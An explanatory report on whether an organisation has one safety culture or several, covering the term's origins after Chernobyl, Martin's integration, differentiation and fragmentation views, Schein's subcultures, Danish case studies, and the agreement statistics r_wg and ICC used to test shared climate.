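# Does an Organisation Have One Safety Culture or Many?

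## What is safety culture, and what does it mean to call it one or many?

Safety culture is the set of values, assumptions and habits concerning danger that members of a group share and that shape what they do. The term comes from the nuclear industry, where it caught on after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and has since spread to hospitals, oil companies, airlines, laboratories and, lately, companies that build artificial intelligence. People use it to explain why two organisations with much the same equipment and the same rulebook differ in how carefully they work. A closely related term, safety climate, is members' perception, at a given time, of how much priority safety really gets.

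Almost everyone who uses either term uses it in the singular. People say that a company has a poor safety culture, or that a hospital is trying to improve its safety culture. Whether the singular is right depends on which of at least three things the speaker means by it.

### Where the term came from

Research on safety climate is older than the phrase "safety culture". In 1980 Dov Zohar, a psychologist in Israel, published a study of 20 Israeli factories, using a 40-statement questionnaire he had written about how much safe conduct mattered at work. Companies with better average answers tended to have safety programmes that inspectors judged more effective. Zohar defined climate as a "molar and unified set of cognitions" about the organisation's safety, where "molar" means taken as a whole (quoted in Griffin and Curcuruto, 2016, *Safety Climate in Organizations*). He also wrote of perceptions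 "that employees share about their work environment" (quoted in Judge, Mosher and Simpson, *Use of Exploratory Factor Analysis to Identify Factors Influencing Safety Climate*). The concept therefore implied unity in two ways from the start, because the perceptions form one whole and employees share them. Zohar checked at least the second, finding that employees of the same company tended to answer alike.

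The phrase "safety culture" appeared six years later, after a reactor at the Chernobyl plant in the Soviet Union blew up during a test. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), used the phrase in its report on the accident but did not clearly define it. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the panel defined it as "that assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that safety issues get the attention they deserve, "as an overriding priority". This definition does not require the individuals to share anything. But the panel did hope they would, since it wrote elsewhere in the report that the highest level of safety comes only when "everyone is dedicated to the common goal".

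The 1991 definition does contain a standard. On this wording, an organisation that neglects danger has too little safety culture, or none, rather than a bad one. The IAEA panel used the term that way in 1992, when it reassessed the Chernobyl accident with new information. It now traced the accident to "deficient safety culture" at the plant and throughout the Soviet organisations that designed, operated and regulated reactors. This judgement of a whole national industry rested partly on the panel's stated assumption that practices at Chernobyl were typical of Soviet plants. A Soviet commission, whose report the panel printed as an annex, offered some support by reporting that psychologists had found Chernobyl's staff no better and no worse than staff elsewhere. But the psychologists had compared personalities and qualifications, which does not show that every plant had the same habits.

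Edwards, Davey and Armstrong (2013), in *Returning to the roots of culture*, distinguish the normative conception of culture, in which a person can be "cultured" or not, from the one anthropologists prefer, in which every group has a culture, admirable or otherwise. Counting cultures requires the anthropologists' conception, because the normative one would exclude a hospital ward with slack habits, when it should count as a ward with a different culture.

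In 1993 a British body, the Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations, wrote the other widely used definition. As Human Factors 101's *Safety culture* gives it, an organisation's safety culture is "the product of individual and group values", along with people's attitudes, perceptions, skills and habits, which together determine how committed the organisation is to managing safety and how good it is at it. The groups may well have different values, and the culture is their combined product. The committee mentions sharing only in its next sentence, which says that organisations with a *positive* safety culture have "shared perceptions of the importance of safety". So under the British definition, an organisation whose departments disagreed would still have a safety culture, though not a positive one. Britain's Health and Safety Executive was still using this wording in an opinion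 piece for the trade magazine HSM (2021), and explained it as the attitudes and values that "your organisation or subsections of your organisation hold", which allows for several cultures in one organisation.

Other official definitions leave little or no room for more than one safety culture in an organisation. The IAEA's 2016 version, reproduced in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), drops the mention of nuclear plants and keeps the rest of the earlier wording. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), asks for more than the IAEA does. Its *Safety Culture*, issued in February 2025, defines the term by the value that "every individual and group at every level" places on safety. Read literally, this definition implies that a power station with one complacent crew has no safety culture at all. ONR probably does not mean it so strictly, but the wording does make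 uniformity part of what safety culture is. Under this definition, a survey that finds differences between crews can show only that the station falls short, not that it has two safety cultures.

### Culture, climate and the questionnaire

Culture in the full sense consists of basic assumptions that people seldom notice they hold. Edwards and colleagues quote the organisational psychologist Edgar Schein, who described it as a pattern of such assumptions that a group works out as it copes with its problems, and then teaches to newcomers as the correct way to think and feel. An experienced worker who assumes that only beginners need goggles may never have put the thought into words, and would probably deny it if asked on a form.

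Safety climate is closer to the surface than culture, so people can report on it. Glendon and Stanton's *Perspectives on safety culture* compares a climate survey to a snapshot of some aspects of the culture. If managers stop the production line over a small leak on Monday, the climate may look better by Friday, but the belief about goggles will most likely be unchanged.

The distinction between culture and climate matters for reading the evidence, because a questionnaire measures little beyond climate. Glendon and Stanton's rule of thumb is that researchers who use only a questionnaire are measuring some aspect of climate, whatever they call it. Griffin and Curcuruto complain that numerous studies of "safety culture" rely on surveys that measure climate, so many of the published figures on whether an organisation has one safety culture or several describe perceptions at one moment.

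Borys (2014), in *Organisational Culture*, a chapter of a handbook for safety professionals, found the concept of safety culture "confusing and ambiguous", saw little evidence linking it to safety performance, and advised companies to change the practices that control risk directly. Griffin and Curcuruto are much more positive about safety climate, which they think substantial research has linked to safety outcomes in healthcare, manufacturing, mining and transport. Measurement may explain part of this difference. They cite a meta-analysis, a pooling of earlier studies, in which questionnaires confined to perceptions tended to predict accidents better than those that also covered attitudes, beliefs and general job stress. If that is right, the vagueness Borys criticises also makes questionnaires worse at predicting accidents.

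Questionnaire respondents mark how far they agree with each statement in a list, commonly on a five-point scale from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". ONR's list of good and bad signs shows what such statements are like. "If something feels unsafe, workers always stop and question why" is a sign of a healthy culture, and "Safety is seen as a tick-box exercise" is a sign of an unhealthy one. The researcher reverses the scores for unhealthy statements, so that a 5 becomes a 1 and a high score is always good.

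Researchers then group the statements into dimensions, which are separately scored aspects of safety such as teamwork or error reporting. They usually use factor analysis, a statistical method that finds statements people tend to answer alike. If people who agree that managers act on warnings also tend to agree that managers visit the shop floor, the two statements probably belong together. Glendon and Stanton's questionnaire began with more than 300 candidate statements and ended with 58, rated on a nine-point scale, in eight dimensions ranging from work pressure to the supply of spare parts. *Safety Climate in High Safety Maturity Organisations* describes a similar process in Italy, where the questionnaire's designers worked with safety managers from 15 large companies, tested their statements on 880 people in four companies, and ended with 60 statements in eight dimensions. The matching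 number of dimensions seems to be a coincidence. Griffin and Curcuruto report that earlier reviewers had counted more than fifty different variables in safety climate questionnaires, and that the few recurring themes include management's commitment, safety procedures and training.

A person's score on a dimension is the average of their answers to its statements. A unit is a working group such as a ward, a shift or a product team, and its score is the average of its members' scores. The company's score is the average over everyone. Each step loses information, and the company always gets a single score, whether or not its people have anything in common for that score to describe. Glendon and Stanton warn that when researchers pool the answers of several departments, "the methodology imposes uniformity upon the data".

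### Three questions in one

Griffin and Curcuruto call safety climate "multifaceted because it is multidimensional and applies across multiple levels of analysis". They go on to treat dimensions and levels under separate headings, as they should, but the one word covers two quite different ways of being many. Adding the matter of agreement makes three questions:

- Is safety culture one quality, or several dimensions that can rise and fall separately?
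- Do the units of the same organisation differ?
- Do the people within a unit agree with one another?

Answering any one of these questions leaves the other two open. Suppose a paint factory has twelve employees, four each in mixing, packing and maintenance, and all of them fill in a questionnaire with three dimensions: teamwork, error reporting and management support. Here are three ways the averages might come out.

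| What the factory is like | Dimension | Mixing | Packing | Maintenance | Company average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same uneven profile in every unit | Teamwork | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| | Reporting | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| | Management support | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Maintenance lower on reporting only | Teamwork | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| | Reporting | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| | Management support | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
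| Maintenance lower on everything | Teamwork | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| | Reporting | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| | Management support | 4.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |

The last column is the same in all three cases. An owner who saw only the company averages would conclude each time that the factory is good at teamwork and weak on reporting, and might order the same training course for everybody.

If every unit has the same uneven profile, it is fair to speak of one factory-wide climate. It still has separate dimensions, and a single overall score of about 3.7 would bury the weak one. The cause is probably something all the units live with, such as a tedious reporting form or an owner who shouts at people who own up. (Some of the unevenness may also come from the wording. People find it easier to agree that their colleagues are helpful than that they report their own mistakes. That is why researchers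 who study dimensions look mainly at whether scores rise and fall together, and not at which is highest.)

If maintenance scores lower than the other units only on reporting, the factory has one climate for teamwork and for management support, but at least two for reporting. Whether it has one climate or many therefore depends on the dimension. If maintenance instead scores lower by the same amount on every dimension, one general quality is enough to describe how the units differ, but they still differ. Showing that safety climate is a single quality therefore does not show whether the factory has a single climate.

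Units within real companies do differ. Twenty years after his factory study, Zohar (2000), in *A group-level model of safety climate*, surveyed 53 work groups in one manufacturing company and found that people agreed within their groups while the groups differed from one another. He had changed the survey statements to cover supervisors' practices instead of company policies. That probably accounts for some of the result, since employees in different groups were rating different supervisors rather than the same head office. Zohar and Luria (2005), in *Multilevel model of safety climate*, studied both levels. They found that the climates of the organisation and its groups broadly lined up, that groups within a single organisation still varied, and that the organisation's climate affected how safely people behaved only through the climate in their own group. It would be odd to read these results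 as favouring either one culture or many.

The remaining question is whether people within a unit agree, which the table cannot show. The 2.0 for reporting in maintenance could come from all four people scoring 2, or from the three fitters scoring 1 and their foreman scoring 5. In the second case, nobody in the unit holds the middling-to-poor view that the average suggests.

Researchers differ over what to call the divided case. For Griffin and Curcuruto, individual perceptions amount to a safety climate only when the members of a group share them, so the maintenance unit would have four opinions about reporting but no climate for it. Others treat agreement as a matter of degree and call it climate strength. The second usage seems better, because how good a climate is and how far people agree about it appear to have different causes. *Climate as a social-cognitive construction of supervisory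 safety practices* reports a study of supervisors' scripts, their settled routines for handling work situations. Scripts that put safety first predicted a better climate, while how closely members agreed depended on how simple the scripts were and how much they varied between situations. Presumably, a supervisor who always put output first could have a crew that agreed almost completely that safety comes last.

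How the researcher groups employees also changes the meaning of the foreman's lone 5. If the groups follow the work people do, he belongs to maintenance, and his score counts as disagreement within that unit. The researcher could instead group people by rank, which would put him with the foremen of mixing and packing, who may well have scored 5 too. The same score would then be part of a difference between foremen and the people they supervise.

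## Must a culture be shared by the whole organisation?

Almost every definition of culture requires the members of a group to share something, but hardly any specifies how big the group has to be. Guldenmund (2010), in *Understanding and Exploring Safety Culture*, treats it as essential that "a (relevant) group of people" shares the assumptions, but leaves open which group is relevant. Writers on safety disagree about how widely a culture must be shared. Silbey (2009), reviewing the subject for sociologists, noticed that engineers and management scholars seem to mean something stable that everybody has in common. By contrast, Icsi, an institute that promotes safety culture in industry, describes four types in *Different types of safety culture*, from the fatalistic, whose members think nothing can influence safety, to the integrated, and adds that any one company usually contains several.

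### Three views and their evidence

Researchers who study organisational culture in general had the same disagreement. In *Cultures in Organizations* (1992), Martin, a professor of organisational behaviour, sorted their work into three views.

On the integration view, an organisation has one culture that all its members share. Researchers who take this view look for consistency. If a company professes equality, they check whether the bosses answer their own telephones and whether the stories employees tell have the same moral. In one such story, a 22-year-old guard at IBM stopped the company's president, Watson, at the door of a secure area because he was wearing an orange badge instead of the required green one. Somebody in his party hissed at her, but Watson silenced them with a raised hand, and one of the men went to fetch the right badge. An integration researcher takes the story as evidence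 that the rules at IBM apply to everyone.

Martin complains that these researchers leave no room for dissenters. In one account of a staff party for the Los Angeles Olympics, a vice president breaks down over a story about the torch relay and everyone in the room weeps, though some of those present were probably embarrassed.

On the differentiation view, people agree only within subcultures, and the researcher looks for where agreement stops. Evidence for this view includes managers who say one thing and do another, and workers who doubt what managers tell them about danger. Even declarations of unity can be evidence for it. Martin cites a study of machinists who praised their firm in much the same words as its managers did, and who used that praise to claim superiority over other groups on the shop floor. An integration researcher could have quoted the same remarks as proof of a common culture.

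On the fragmentation view, subcultures are unstable too. People side with different colleagues on different issues, and the issues that matter change from day to day. Fragmentation researchers treat ambiguity as their main evidence, while the other two kinds of researcher tend to set it aside. To a fragmentation researcher, the IBM story is worth telling only because people assume that most top executives ignore company rules. A listener might also wonder why Watson didn't fetch the badge himself.

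Martin's most serious example is the collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife airport, which killed 583 people. The fog was thick, and the controllers were short-handed, had no ground radar and were working in a second language. A KLM crew radioed "we are now at takeoff", and neither the controllers nor the Pan Am crew still on the runway knew exactly what that meant. KLM's flight engineer asked whether the Pan Am plane was clear. The captain said yes, nobody objected further, and the planes collided 13 seconds later. Spanish investigators thought the captain's prestige may have kept his crew quiet. The case shows how dangerous ambiguity can be, but it is odd evidence about an organisation's culture, because the people who misunderstood one another worked for two airlines and an airport.

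Martin denies that research could ever establish one of these views over the others, because they are frames that researchers impose on what they see. Equally careful researchers can study the same company and reach different conclusions, even when they share a view. Three teams that all defined culture as what is shared studied a company Martin calls GEM Co. The team that read its annual reports found less concern for employees than at other large firms, while the team that collected its stories and rituals found the theme "people are our most important asset". The third team looked for basic assumptions and produced a different list.

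Martin seems right about the views as wholes, but many of the specific claims people make under them can be false. Whether two crews have different rules for entering a storage tank, for example, does not depend on the researcher's temperament. It makes sense to break "one culture" into claims this specific.

### Schein's layers and his three cultures

The psychologist Edgar Schein placed culture in assumptions that people seldom notice. Martin files several of his definitions under integration, but Schein's later work fits there less well. *Three Cultures of Management* (1996) describes three levels of culture. The deepest is tacit assumptions, and above them are espoused values, which reflect how a group would like to be and to appear. The third level, day-to-day behaviour, is a compromise between the assumptions, the values and the demands of the situation. Schein had heard many executives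 tell their subordinates to act as a team and remind them, in the same sentence, that they were all competing for the boss's job. These executives espoused teamwork but assumed that people get ahead on their own.

Units can also match at one level of culture and differ at another. Two departments may profess the same values but make different assumptions about danger. They may also share an assumption but behave differently because one is short of staff. Members cannot easily tell which is the case because, as Guldenmund points out, people notice their own assumptions only when they meet a group with contrasting ones. An employee who has always worked on one ward is therefore poorly placed to judge whether the hospital has one culture.

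Reason (1997) argues in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* that nations get their cultures largely from shared values, while organisations get theirs mainly from shared practices. If that is right, a single organisation-wide culture is easier to achieve than Schein's levels suggest, because managers can standardise practices but can do little to change assumptions directly.

Schein still holds that a company such as IBM or Ford has its own culture, but he thinks every organisation also contains three others, those of operators, engineers and executives. Operators do the organisation's main work, whether in a control room, a cockpit or an office. They learn that their jobs depend on one another and that no rulebook covers every surprise, so they rely on trust and teamwork. Engineers design the technology, and prefer to build safety into the machine and keep people out of it.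 On a flight into Seattle, Schein overheard two engineers agree that the cockpit crew was unnecessary. Executives worry about money, and the higher they rise, the more they manage through reports and control systems instead of through people they know.

Engineers and executives learn their assumptions largely outside the company, from their training and from peers elsewhere, which limits how much any one organisation can change them. A chief executive may come to think like the operators, but the next one will probably bring back the usual executive assumptions.

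Schein's example from nuclear power draws on research by Carroll and Perin. The operators understood how the plant's systems affected one another, while managers one or two levels up saw separate technical and financial issues. Plans to improve a plant often required money for training or bending a formal rule. The engineers then looked for a standard solution that needed no people, the executives looked at the cost, and often nothing happened.

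Another of Schein's examples is less convincing. An airliner crashed a few miles short of the runway after the flight engineer had shouted for several minutes that the fuel was running out, while the captain worked on a problem with the landing gear. In a simulator, pilots in the captain's place also failed to hear the warning unless a fellow pilot of equal or higher rank gave it. Schein interprets this as a conflict between executive and operator cultures, with the captain as the executive. But the captain was busy with an operational task, and Schein himself gives cockpits as an example of where operator culture is found. The case does show that rank can divide a few people in one small room. It is also much the same kind of failure as the silence in the KLM cockpit, which Martin attributes to ambiguity.

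The claim that every organisation has these three cultures is bold, given that it rests on a handful of cases. Lofquist, Dyson and Trønnes found a similar division useful when they compared safety rules with actual routines in a Norwegian oil and gas organisation. They looked at three subcultures, including management and engineering. But a researcher who starts with three groups will report on three groups, so studies also need to measure how often the groups disagree about danger, and by how much.

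Schein thinks each of the three cultures is valid for its own job. Someone has to look after the money, for example. He doesn't want the cultures to merge, only to understand one another well enough to agree on solutions they can all carry out.

### Weick's case for common premises

Karl Weick gives a reason why a hazardous organisation might need more than mutual understanding. He worked with a group at Berkeley that began studying what came to be called high-reliability organisations in the mid-1980s, as Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. These organisations run a hazardous technology with far fewer serious accidents than its complexity would suggest.

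In *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (1987), Weick begins by arguing that technologies have become so complex that the people running them need matching complexity. No head office can foresee every fault or react to it in time, so it has to leave decisions to those on the spot. Their separate decisions will fit together only if they start from the same premises about what counts as danger and what has to give way to it. When a culture supplies those premises, people can coordinate without a supervisor. Suppose a technician on the night shift hears an odd noise in a pump and nobody senior is awake. If both shifts take it for granted that a suspect pump gets switched off, the technician can act alone and the day shift will understand why the pump is off.

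Lists of what such organisations have in common, like the one in *High reliability organizations* (2019), can therefore include both decentralised authority and a strong common culture without contradiction. Vogus, Sutcliffe and Weick still use the word "premises" in *Doing No Harm*, where they write that safety culture in health care involves actions that single out the premises relevant to safety.

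Weick's reasoning is good, but it gives integration researchers only limited support. He argues that an organisation needs shared premises, which does not show that any particular organisation has them. It also needs only a few, and only among groups whose decisions affect one another. Two chemical plants on different continents, for example, may never have to coordinate a shutdown. Outside those premises, Weick's idea of matching complexity implies that an organisation needs people who notice different things, and some researchers think this variety protects against accidents.

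### Ten safety cultures in three Danish firms

Richter and Koch (2004), in *Integration, differentiation and ambiguity in safety cultures*, applied a scheme like Martin's to Danish manufacturing. They used ethnography to study what hazards, accidents and prevention meant to the people concerned, and concluded that a firm usually has several safety cultures that need to be distinguished. In the case they present, they identified three, which they named Production, Welfare and Master. People in the Production culture found risk acceptable and believed that skilful workers were not in danger. People in the other two cultures found risk unacceptable, but those in the Welfare culture focused on preventing accidents and those in the Master culture on reacting to them.

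The three groups hold different assumptions, and these would affect ordinary work. If a machine caught somebody's sleeve, the first group might conclude that he was clumsy, the second might ask which other machines could do the same, and the third might fit a guard to that machine.

An earlier project report, Richter (2001), *Nye ledelsesformer, sikkerhedskultur og forebyggelse af ulykker*, identifies ten safety cultures in three medium-sized firms, whose names are invented. The packaging firm, probably the one studied in the later article, had a "producer", a "social" and a "master" culture. The second firm had four cultures, including a "daredevil" and a "policeman" culture. In the third, Richter named one culture after rugby, one after trenches and one after a lonely struggle for safety.

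All three firms met the legal requirements for organising safety work. They assessed risks, kept accident statistics and investigated accidents, and their accident rates were about average for their industries. So a firm can have a single official safety system while its people disagree about whether risk is acceptable at all.

Richter found the same cultures, or elements of them, among top managers, supervisors and machine operators, so the boundaries between cultures did not follow the organisation chart. Richter also accepted that one person could hold several. This fits badly with Schein's division by function and rank. Comparing departments could also miss such subcultures, because a culture with a few adherents in every department would leave all the departmental averages alike.

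The count of ten may partly reflect the tradition Richter worked in, which, in her own description, understands organisations as multicultural from the outset. The rival tradition typically looks for one culture per organisation. Another ethnographer might have counted six, or fifteen. The opposing beliefs about risk are better evidence than the count. Richter and Koch also report some ambiguity and some elements common to all three cultures in their case, though they judged the differences relatively strong.

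### What divides an organisation and what holds it together

Any organisation above a certain size divides its work and ranks its people, and either can produce a cultural boundary. People who do the same task come to see others as outsiders, and supervisors have experiences that the people under them don't. Profession and nationality can also produce boundaries. A doctor may be culturally closer to doctors elsewhere than to porters in the same hospital, and Polish builders on a Norwegian site may differ from their Norwegian colleagues in how readily they contradict a manager. None of these differences necessarily creates a boundary, so researchers have to check whether it does in each organisation.

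Five things pull the other way:

- Most members may come from the same country, and so share a language and general ideas about how to behave.
- They have the same top managers, whose choice of whom to promote shows everyone how to get ahead.
- They work within one formal structure, with common procedures and a common management system.
- The organisation has declared values, which at least some of its members know.
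- They may remember the same disaster. People in the Norwegian oil industry still refer to the capsizing of the *Alexander Kielland* rig.

People in an organisation share points of reference more reliably than they share opinions. Everyone in a firm may know that the manager who halted production last spring did not get promoted, but one crew may conclude that the company punishes caution, and another that he was never good at his job.

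### The argument from variation

People who reject the singular often have something like this argument in mind:

1. A group's culture is what its members share.
2. The members of an organisation's different units do not share their values, assumptions and habits concerning danger.
3. Therefore the organisation has no single safety culture.

One could deny that a culture requires agreement. The British definition of 1993 treats safety culture as the joint product of everyone's values, whether or not they agree. Some fragmentation researchers also think agreement is unnecessary. Martin quotes Martha Feldman's suggestion that members are held together by a common sense of which issues are relevant, even if they take opposite sides on them. On that view, a firm where everybody argues about whether to stop the line would have a culture that is missing from a firm where nobody has thought about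 it.

I would still keep the premise that a culture must be shared. Feldman's proposal is hardly a reason to drop it, since a common sense of what is relevant is itself shared. The British definition does not require sharing, but every group of people with values, including the passengers on a bus, has a joint product of some kind. Under that definition, saying that an organisation has one safety culture would tell us almost nothing.

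The second premise needs more evidence than people usually offer. Units can act differently because their circumstances differ. Suppose one maintenance crew works next door to the permit office, while another is a twenty-minute walk away and often starts work without a permit. If the crews swapped buildings and their conduct changed within the week, the difference was due to the walk. Differences in questionnaire scores can also come from circumstances, and they are differences of climate, not necessarily of culture.

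The premise also depends on where one draws the units. *From crew to country* (2013) is a study of 28 Danish carpenters who did renovation work for a firm of about 100 people. Most surveys would treat such a crew as one unit, but the researchers distinguished four cultures in it. Martin quotes a writer who divides further, until each individual lives in a slightly different subculture. If any difference ruled out a common culture, crews and wards would not have one either, and "many cultures" would be as wrong as "one". Anyone who uses the argument has to say how large a difference counts and apply the same standard within units as between them.

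The argument is weakest in the step to its conclusion. Units that differ in some of their assumptions may share others, just as speakers of two dialects share a language. The carpenters had a common culture of pride in their work, which overlapped with the four that divided them. Some of the definitions Martin collects from differentiation researchers explicitly describe subcultures as embedded in a common culture, which they either intensify or depart from. An organisation can therefore have a common culture and several subcultures at the same time. Ruling out a common safety culture would require a stronger second premise, that the units share nothing that bears on danger, and a list of differences cannot establish that.

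However, even when unit cultures are nested within a wider one, it is not always right to speak of a single safety culture. What the units share may have little to do with danger. Pride in good work might make a carpenter careful, or it might make him refuse to wear a harness. What they share may also be too general to guide anyone. If the units of a refinery share only the belief that safety is important, the technician cannot work out from it what to do about the pump. And managers may simply have claimed that the units share something, as differentiation researchers tend to suspect.

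So variation within an organisation does not prove that it lacks a single safety culture, but it is fair to ask people who say theirs has one to name what everybody shares.

### Five claims in one sentence

Someone who says "We have one safety culture" could be making at least five different claims. The list below is this report's own analysis.

| What the sentence may claim | What would refute it |
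|---|---|
| The same rules and declared values apply everywhere | A unit with a different rule for the same hazard, or one that the company's policy exempts |
| Members everywhere hold the same deep assumptions about danger | Two groups that face the same hazard with the same means, and whose reasons for what they do rest on incompatible beliefs |
| Every unit gets a similar score | A difference between unit averages that is too large for chance and large enough to matter in practice |
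| Members throughout the organisation agree | Widely scattered answers to the same question, even if all the unit averages are equal |
| No unit falls below a stated minimum | A single unit below it |

The claim about rules is the easiest to check and implies the least. It was probably true of the Danish firms, but the claim about assumptions was false of at least one of them, since some of its people found risk acceptable and others did not. Refuting that claim takes observation and long conversations because, as Schein warns, behaviour alone is a poor guide to what people assume.

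Units can have similar average scores even when their members disagree, because opposite answers can cancel out in an average, as they might in the paint factory's maintenance unit. But if everyone in the factory gives nearly the same answer, the unit averages must be close together.

Unlike the other claims, the claim about a minimum does not require anybody to share anything. If the minimum is 3.5, units that score 4.8, 4.2 and 3.6 all meet it despite their differences, whereas three units that all score 2.0 fail. The company has to state the minimum before it sees the results, because otherwise it can always choose one that its worst unit meets. This is the claim that a regulator or a patient has most reason to care about, since people get hurt in particular units. A company-wide average cannot support it.

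## How do researchers tell whether a group shares a culture?

Researchers can calculate from survey responses whether every unit gets a similar score and whether members throughout the organisation agree. These are two of the things people may mean when they say "We have one safety culture." The statistics come from psychologists who study teams and often want to measure a property of the team but can only question individuals.

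Nijstad, Homan and colleagues (2025), in *Data Aggregation in Team Research*, point out that agreement among members does not matter for every property of a team. A researcher can calculate a team's age diversity from its members' birthdays, whatever the members think. But researchers usually assume that climate exists in the team and that members experience it in much the same way. If the members' answers are far apart, the average may not measure anything.

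### Agreement within a team

The most common index of within-group agreement is r_wg:

r_wg = 1 − s²/σ²

The researcher calculates s², the variance of a team's answers, by squaring each answer's distance from the team's average, adding up the squares and dividing by the number of people minus one. The other term, σ², is the variance that random answering would give. If people picked each of A options equally often, it would be (A² − 1)/12, which is 2 on a five-point scale. The value of r_wg is 1 when everyone gives the same answer, because s² is then 0, and it is 0 when the answers are as scattered as random ones.

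Suppose a company has three teams of four people, and everyone rates the statement "People here stop work when something looks unsafe". Team A answers 5, 5, 4, 4, team B answers 4, 4, 3, 3, and team C answers 3, 3, 2, 2. Team A's average is 4.5, and each answer is half a point away from it. The four squared differences of 0.25 add up to 1, so s² is one third, and r_wg is 1 − 0.33/2, or 0.83. Teams B and C have the same spread around lower averages, so they also get 0.83. For all twelve answers together, the average is 3.5, s² is 1 and r_wg is only 0.50, so people agree much more within their teams than across the company.

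### Differences between teams

To find out how much people's answers depend on which team they belong to, researchers compare two quantities. The mean square between groups (MSB) measures how far apart the team averages are. To calculate it, researchers square the difference between each team's average and the company's average, add up the squares, multiply the total by the number of people in each team (k), and divide by the number of teams minus one. Here, MSB is 4 × (1² + 0² + 1²)/2 = 4. The mean square within groups (MSW) measures how much people differ from their own teammates. When all the teams are the same size, MSW is the average of the teams' variances, which is 0.33 here.

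If teams made no difference to the answers, MSB and MSW would be about equal, apart from chance. The two intraclass correlations therefore start from how far MSB exceeds MSW:

ICC(1) = (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW)

ICC(2) = (MSB − MSW) / MSB

ICC(1) is the share of the variation in answers that lies between teams. For the three teams it is 3.67/5, or 0.73, and the remaining 0.27 lies between teammates. Bliese (2026) illustrates an ICC(1) above zero with people who are randomly assigned to rooms of different temperatures and estimate how warm their room is. Each estimate is a bit off, but people in the same room give similar answers because they all feel the room's real temperature.

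ICC(2) is the reliability of a team's average, or how dependably it distinguishes the team from others. Here it is 3.67/4, or 0.92. It depends heavily on how many people answer. With an ICC(1) of 0.10, the averages of units with five respondents each have an ICC(2) of 0.36, while units with fifty get 0.85, though nobody in the larger units agrees any more closely. (The label can mislead. In the statistics program SPSS, "ICC(2)" refers to a different model, which NeoAcademic's *Computing Intraclass Correlations (ICC) as Estimates of Interrater Reliability in SPSS* (2011) explains.)

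### Three companies with the same average

The table compares the first company with two others. Every team answers 5, 4, 3, 2 in the second company and 4, 4, 3, 3 in the third.

| | First company | Second company | Third company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A | 5, 5, 4, 4 | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 4, 4, 3, 3 |
| Team B | 4, 4, 3, 3 | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 4, 4, 3, 3 |
| Team C | 3, 3, 2, 2 | 5, 4, 3, 2 | 4, 4, 3, 3 |
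| Company average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| r_wg in each team | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| r_wg for all twelve people | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.86 |
| ICC(1) | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |

In the second and third companies, the team averages are identical, so MSB is 0. ICC(1) is then negative, which researchers treat as 0, and ICC(2) is undefined.

An average cannot show whether people share a culture. All three companies average 3.5, but the first has three local climates, the second has no shared climate at any level, and only the third has something like a single company-wide climate. Team averages are not enough either, since they are the same in the second company as in the third. To tell whether an organisation has one climate, researchers need to check both that agreement is high across the whole organisation and that its units differ little.

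In real surveys, an average can hide large differences between work areas. *The Safety Attitudes Questionnaire*, by Sexton, Helmreich and colleagues, covers 203 clinical areas in the United States, Britain and New Zealand. Across all of them, one respondent in five found it difficult to speak up about a problem with a patient's care, but the share ranged from none of the staff in some areas to half in others.

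### Where the cut-offs come from

Researchers usually treat an r_wg of 0.70 as enough agreement for a group's average to represent the group. They commonly want an ICC(2) of 0.70 too, but accept a much lower ICC(1), often 0.05 or 0.10, because most of the variation in organisations is between individuals.

Lee and Lee (2024), in *Effects of Hierarchical Unit Culture and Power Distance Orientation on Nurses' Silence*, used all three indices. They asked 730 nurses in 88 South Korean hospital units how hierarchical their unit was. The average r_wg was 0.83, ICC(1) was 0.15 and ICC(2) was 0.70. They concluded that nurses in the same unit shared a perception, so they used the average of the nurses' answers as the unit's score. (By the formula above, an ICC(1) of 0.15 with about eight nurses per unit should give an ICC(2) nearer 0.59, so they may have calculated it some other way.) The r_wg could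 be high even though 85% of the variation was between nurses in the same unit, because r_wg compares the nurses' answers with random answers, while ICC(1) compares them with answers from other units. If nearly everyone in every unit gives a 3 or a 4, r_wg can be high while ICC(1) is low.

Researchers cite two papers for the 0.70 cut-off for r_wg, one by the psychologist Larry James (1982) and one by James and two colleagues (1984). For *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, Lance, Butts and Michels (2006) checked both and found that neither mentions a cut-off of 0.70. It seems to come from a telephone call between James and another researcher in February 1987, and from a chapter James published in 1988, in which he used 0.70 in his examples without explicitly recommending it. Lance and colleagues found nobody who had cited the chapter.

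The number probably came from a rule of thumb about the reliability of tests, which is different from agreement. If one inspector rates three sites 1, 2 and 3 and another rates them 3, 4 and 5, their ratings are perfectly consistent but never agree. Researchers had also misremembered the reliability rule. Jum Nunnally, who proposed it, had suggested 0.70 for early work where researchers want to save time, and 0.80 for most basic research.

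Some methodologists prefer bands to a single cut-off. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, reports a scheme in which values up to 0.30 mean no agreement, up to 0.50 weak agreement, up to 0.70 moderate, up to 0.90 strong, and above 0.90 very strong. Bands avoid treating 0.69 and 0.71 as opposites, but their boundaries are also conventions.

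How researchers apply a cut-off also matters. Lance and colleagues found that some researchers average r_wg across all their groups, others require a certain percentage of groups to pass, and others drop the groups that fail. Dropping them is reasonable if the aim is a clean measure of climate in the groups that have one. But if the question is whether an organisation has a common culture, dropping the divided groups discards evidence against it.

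A further problem is that the version of r_wg for scales with several questions rises with the number of questions, even when people agree no better on any of them. Suppose the average variance on each question is 1.5, which is close to random answering. A single question then gives an r_wg of 0.25. O'Neill's figures for the version with several questions are 0.40 with two, 0.63 with five and 0.77 with ten. A ten-question scale would therefore pass the usual cut-off with a level of agreement that would count as none on a single question. If Lee and Lee's 0.83 comes from this version, it corresponds to only about 0.49 on each of their five questions.

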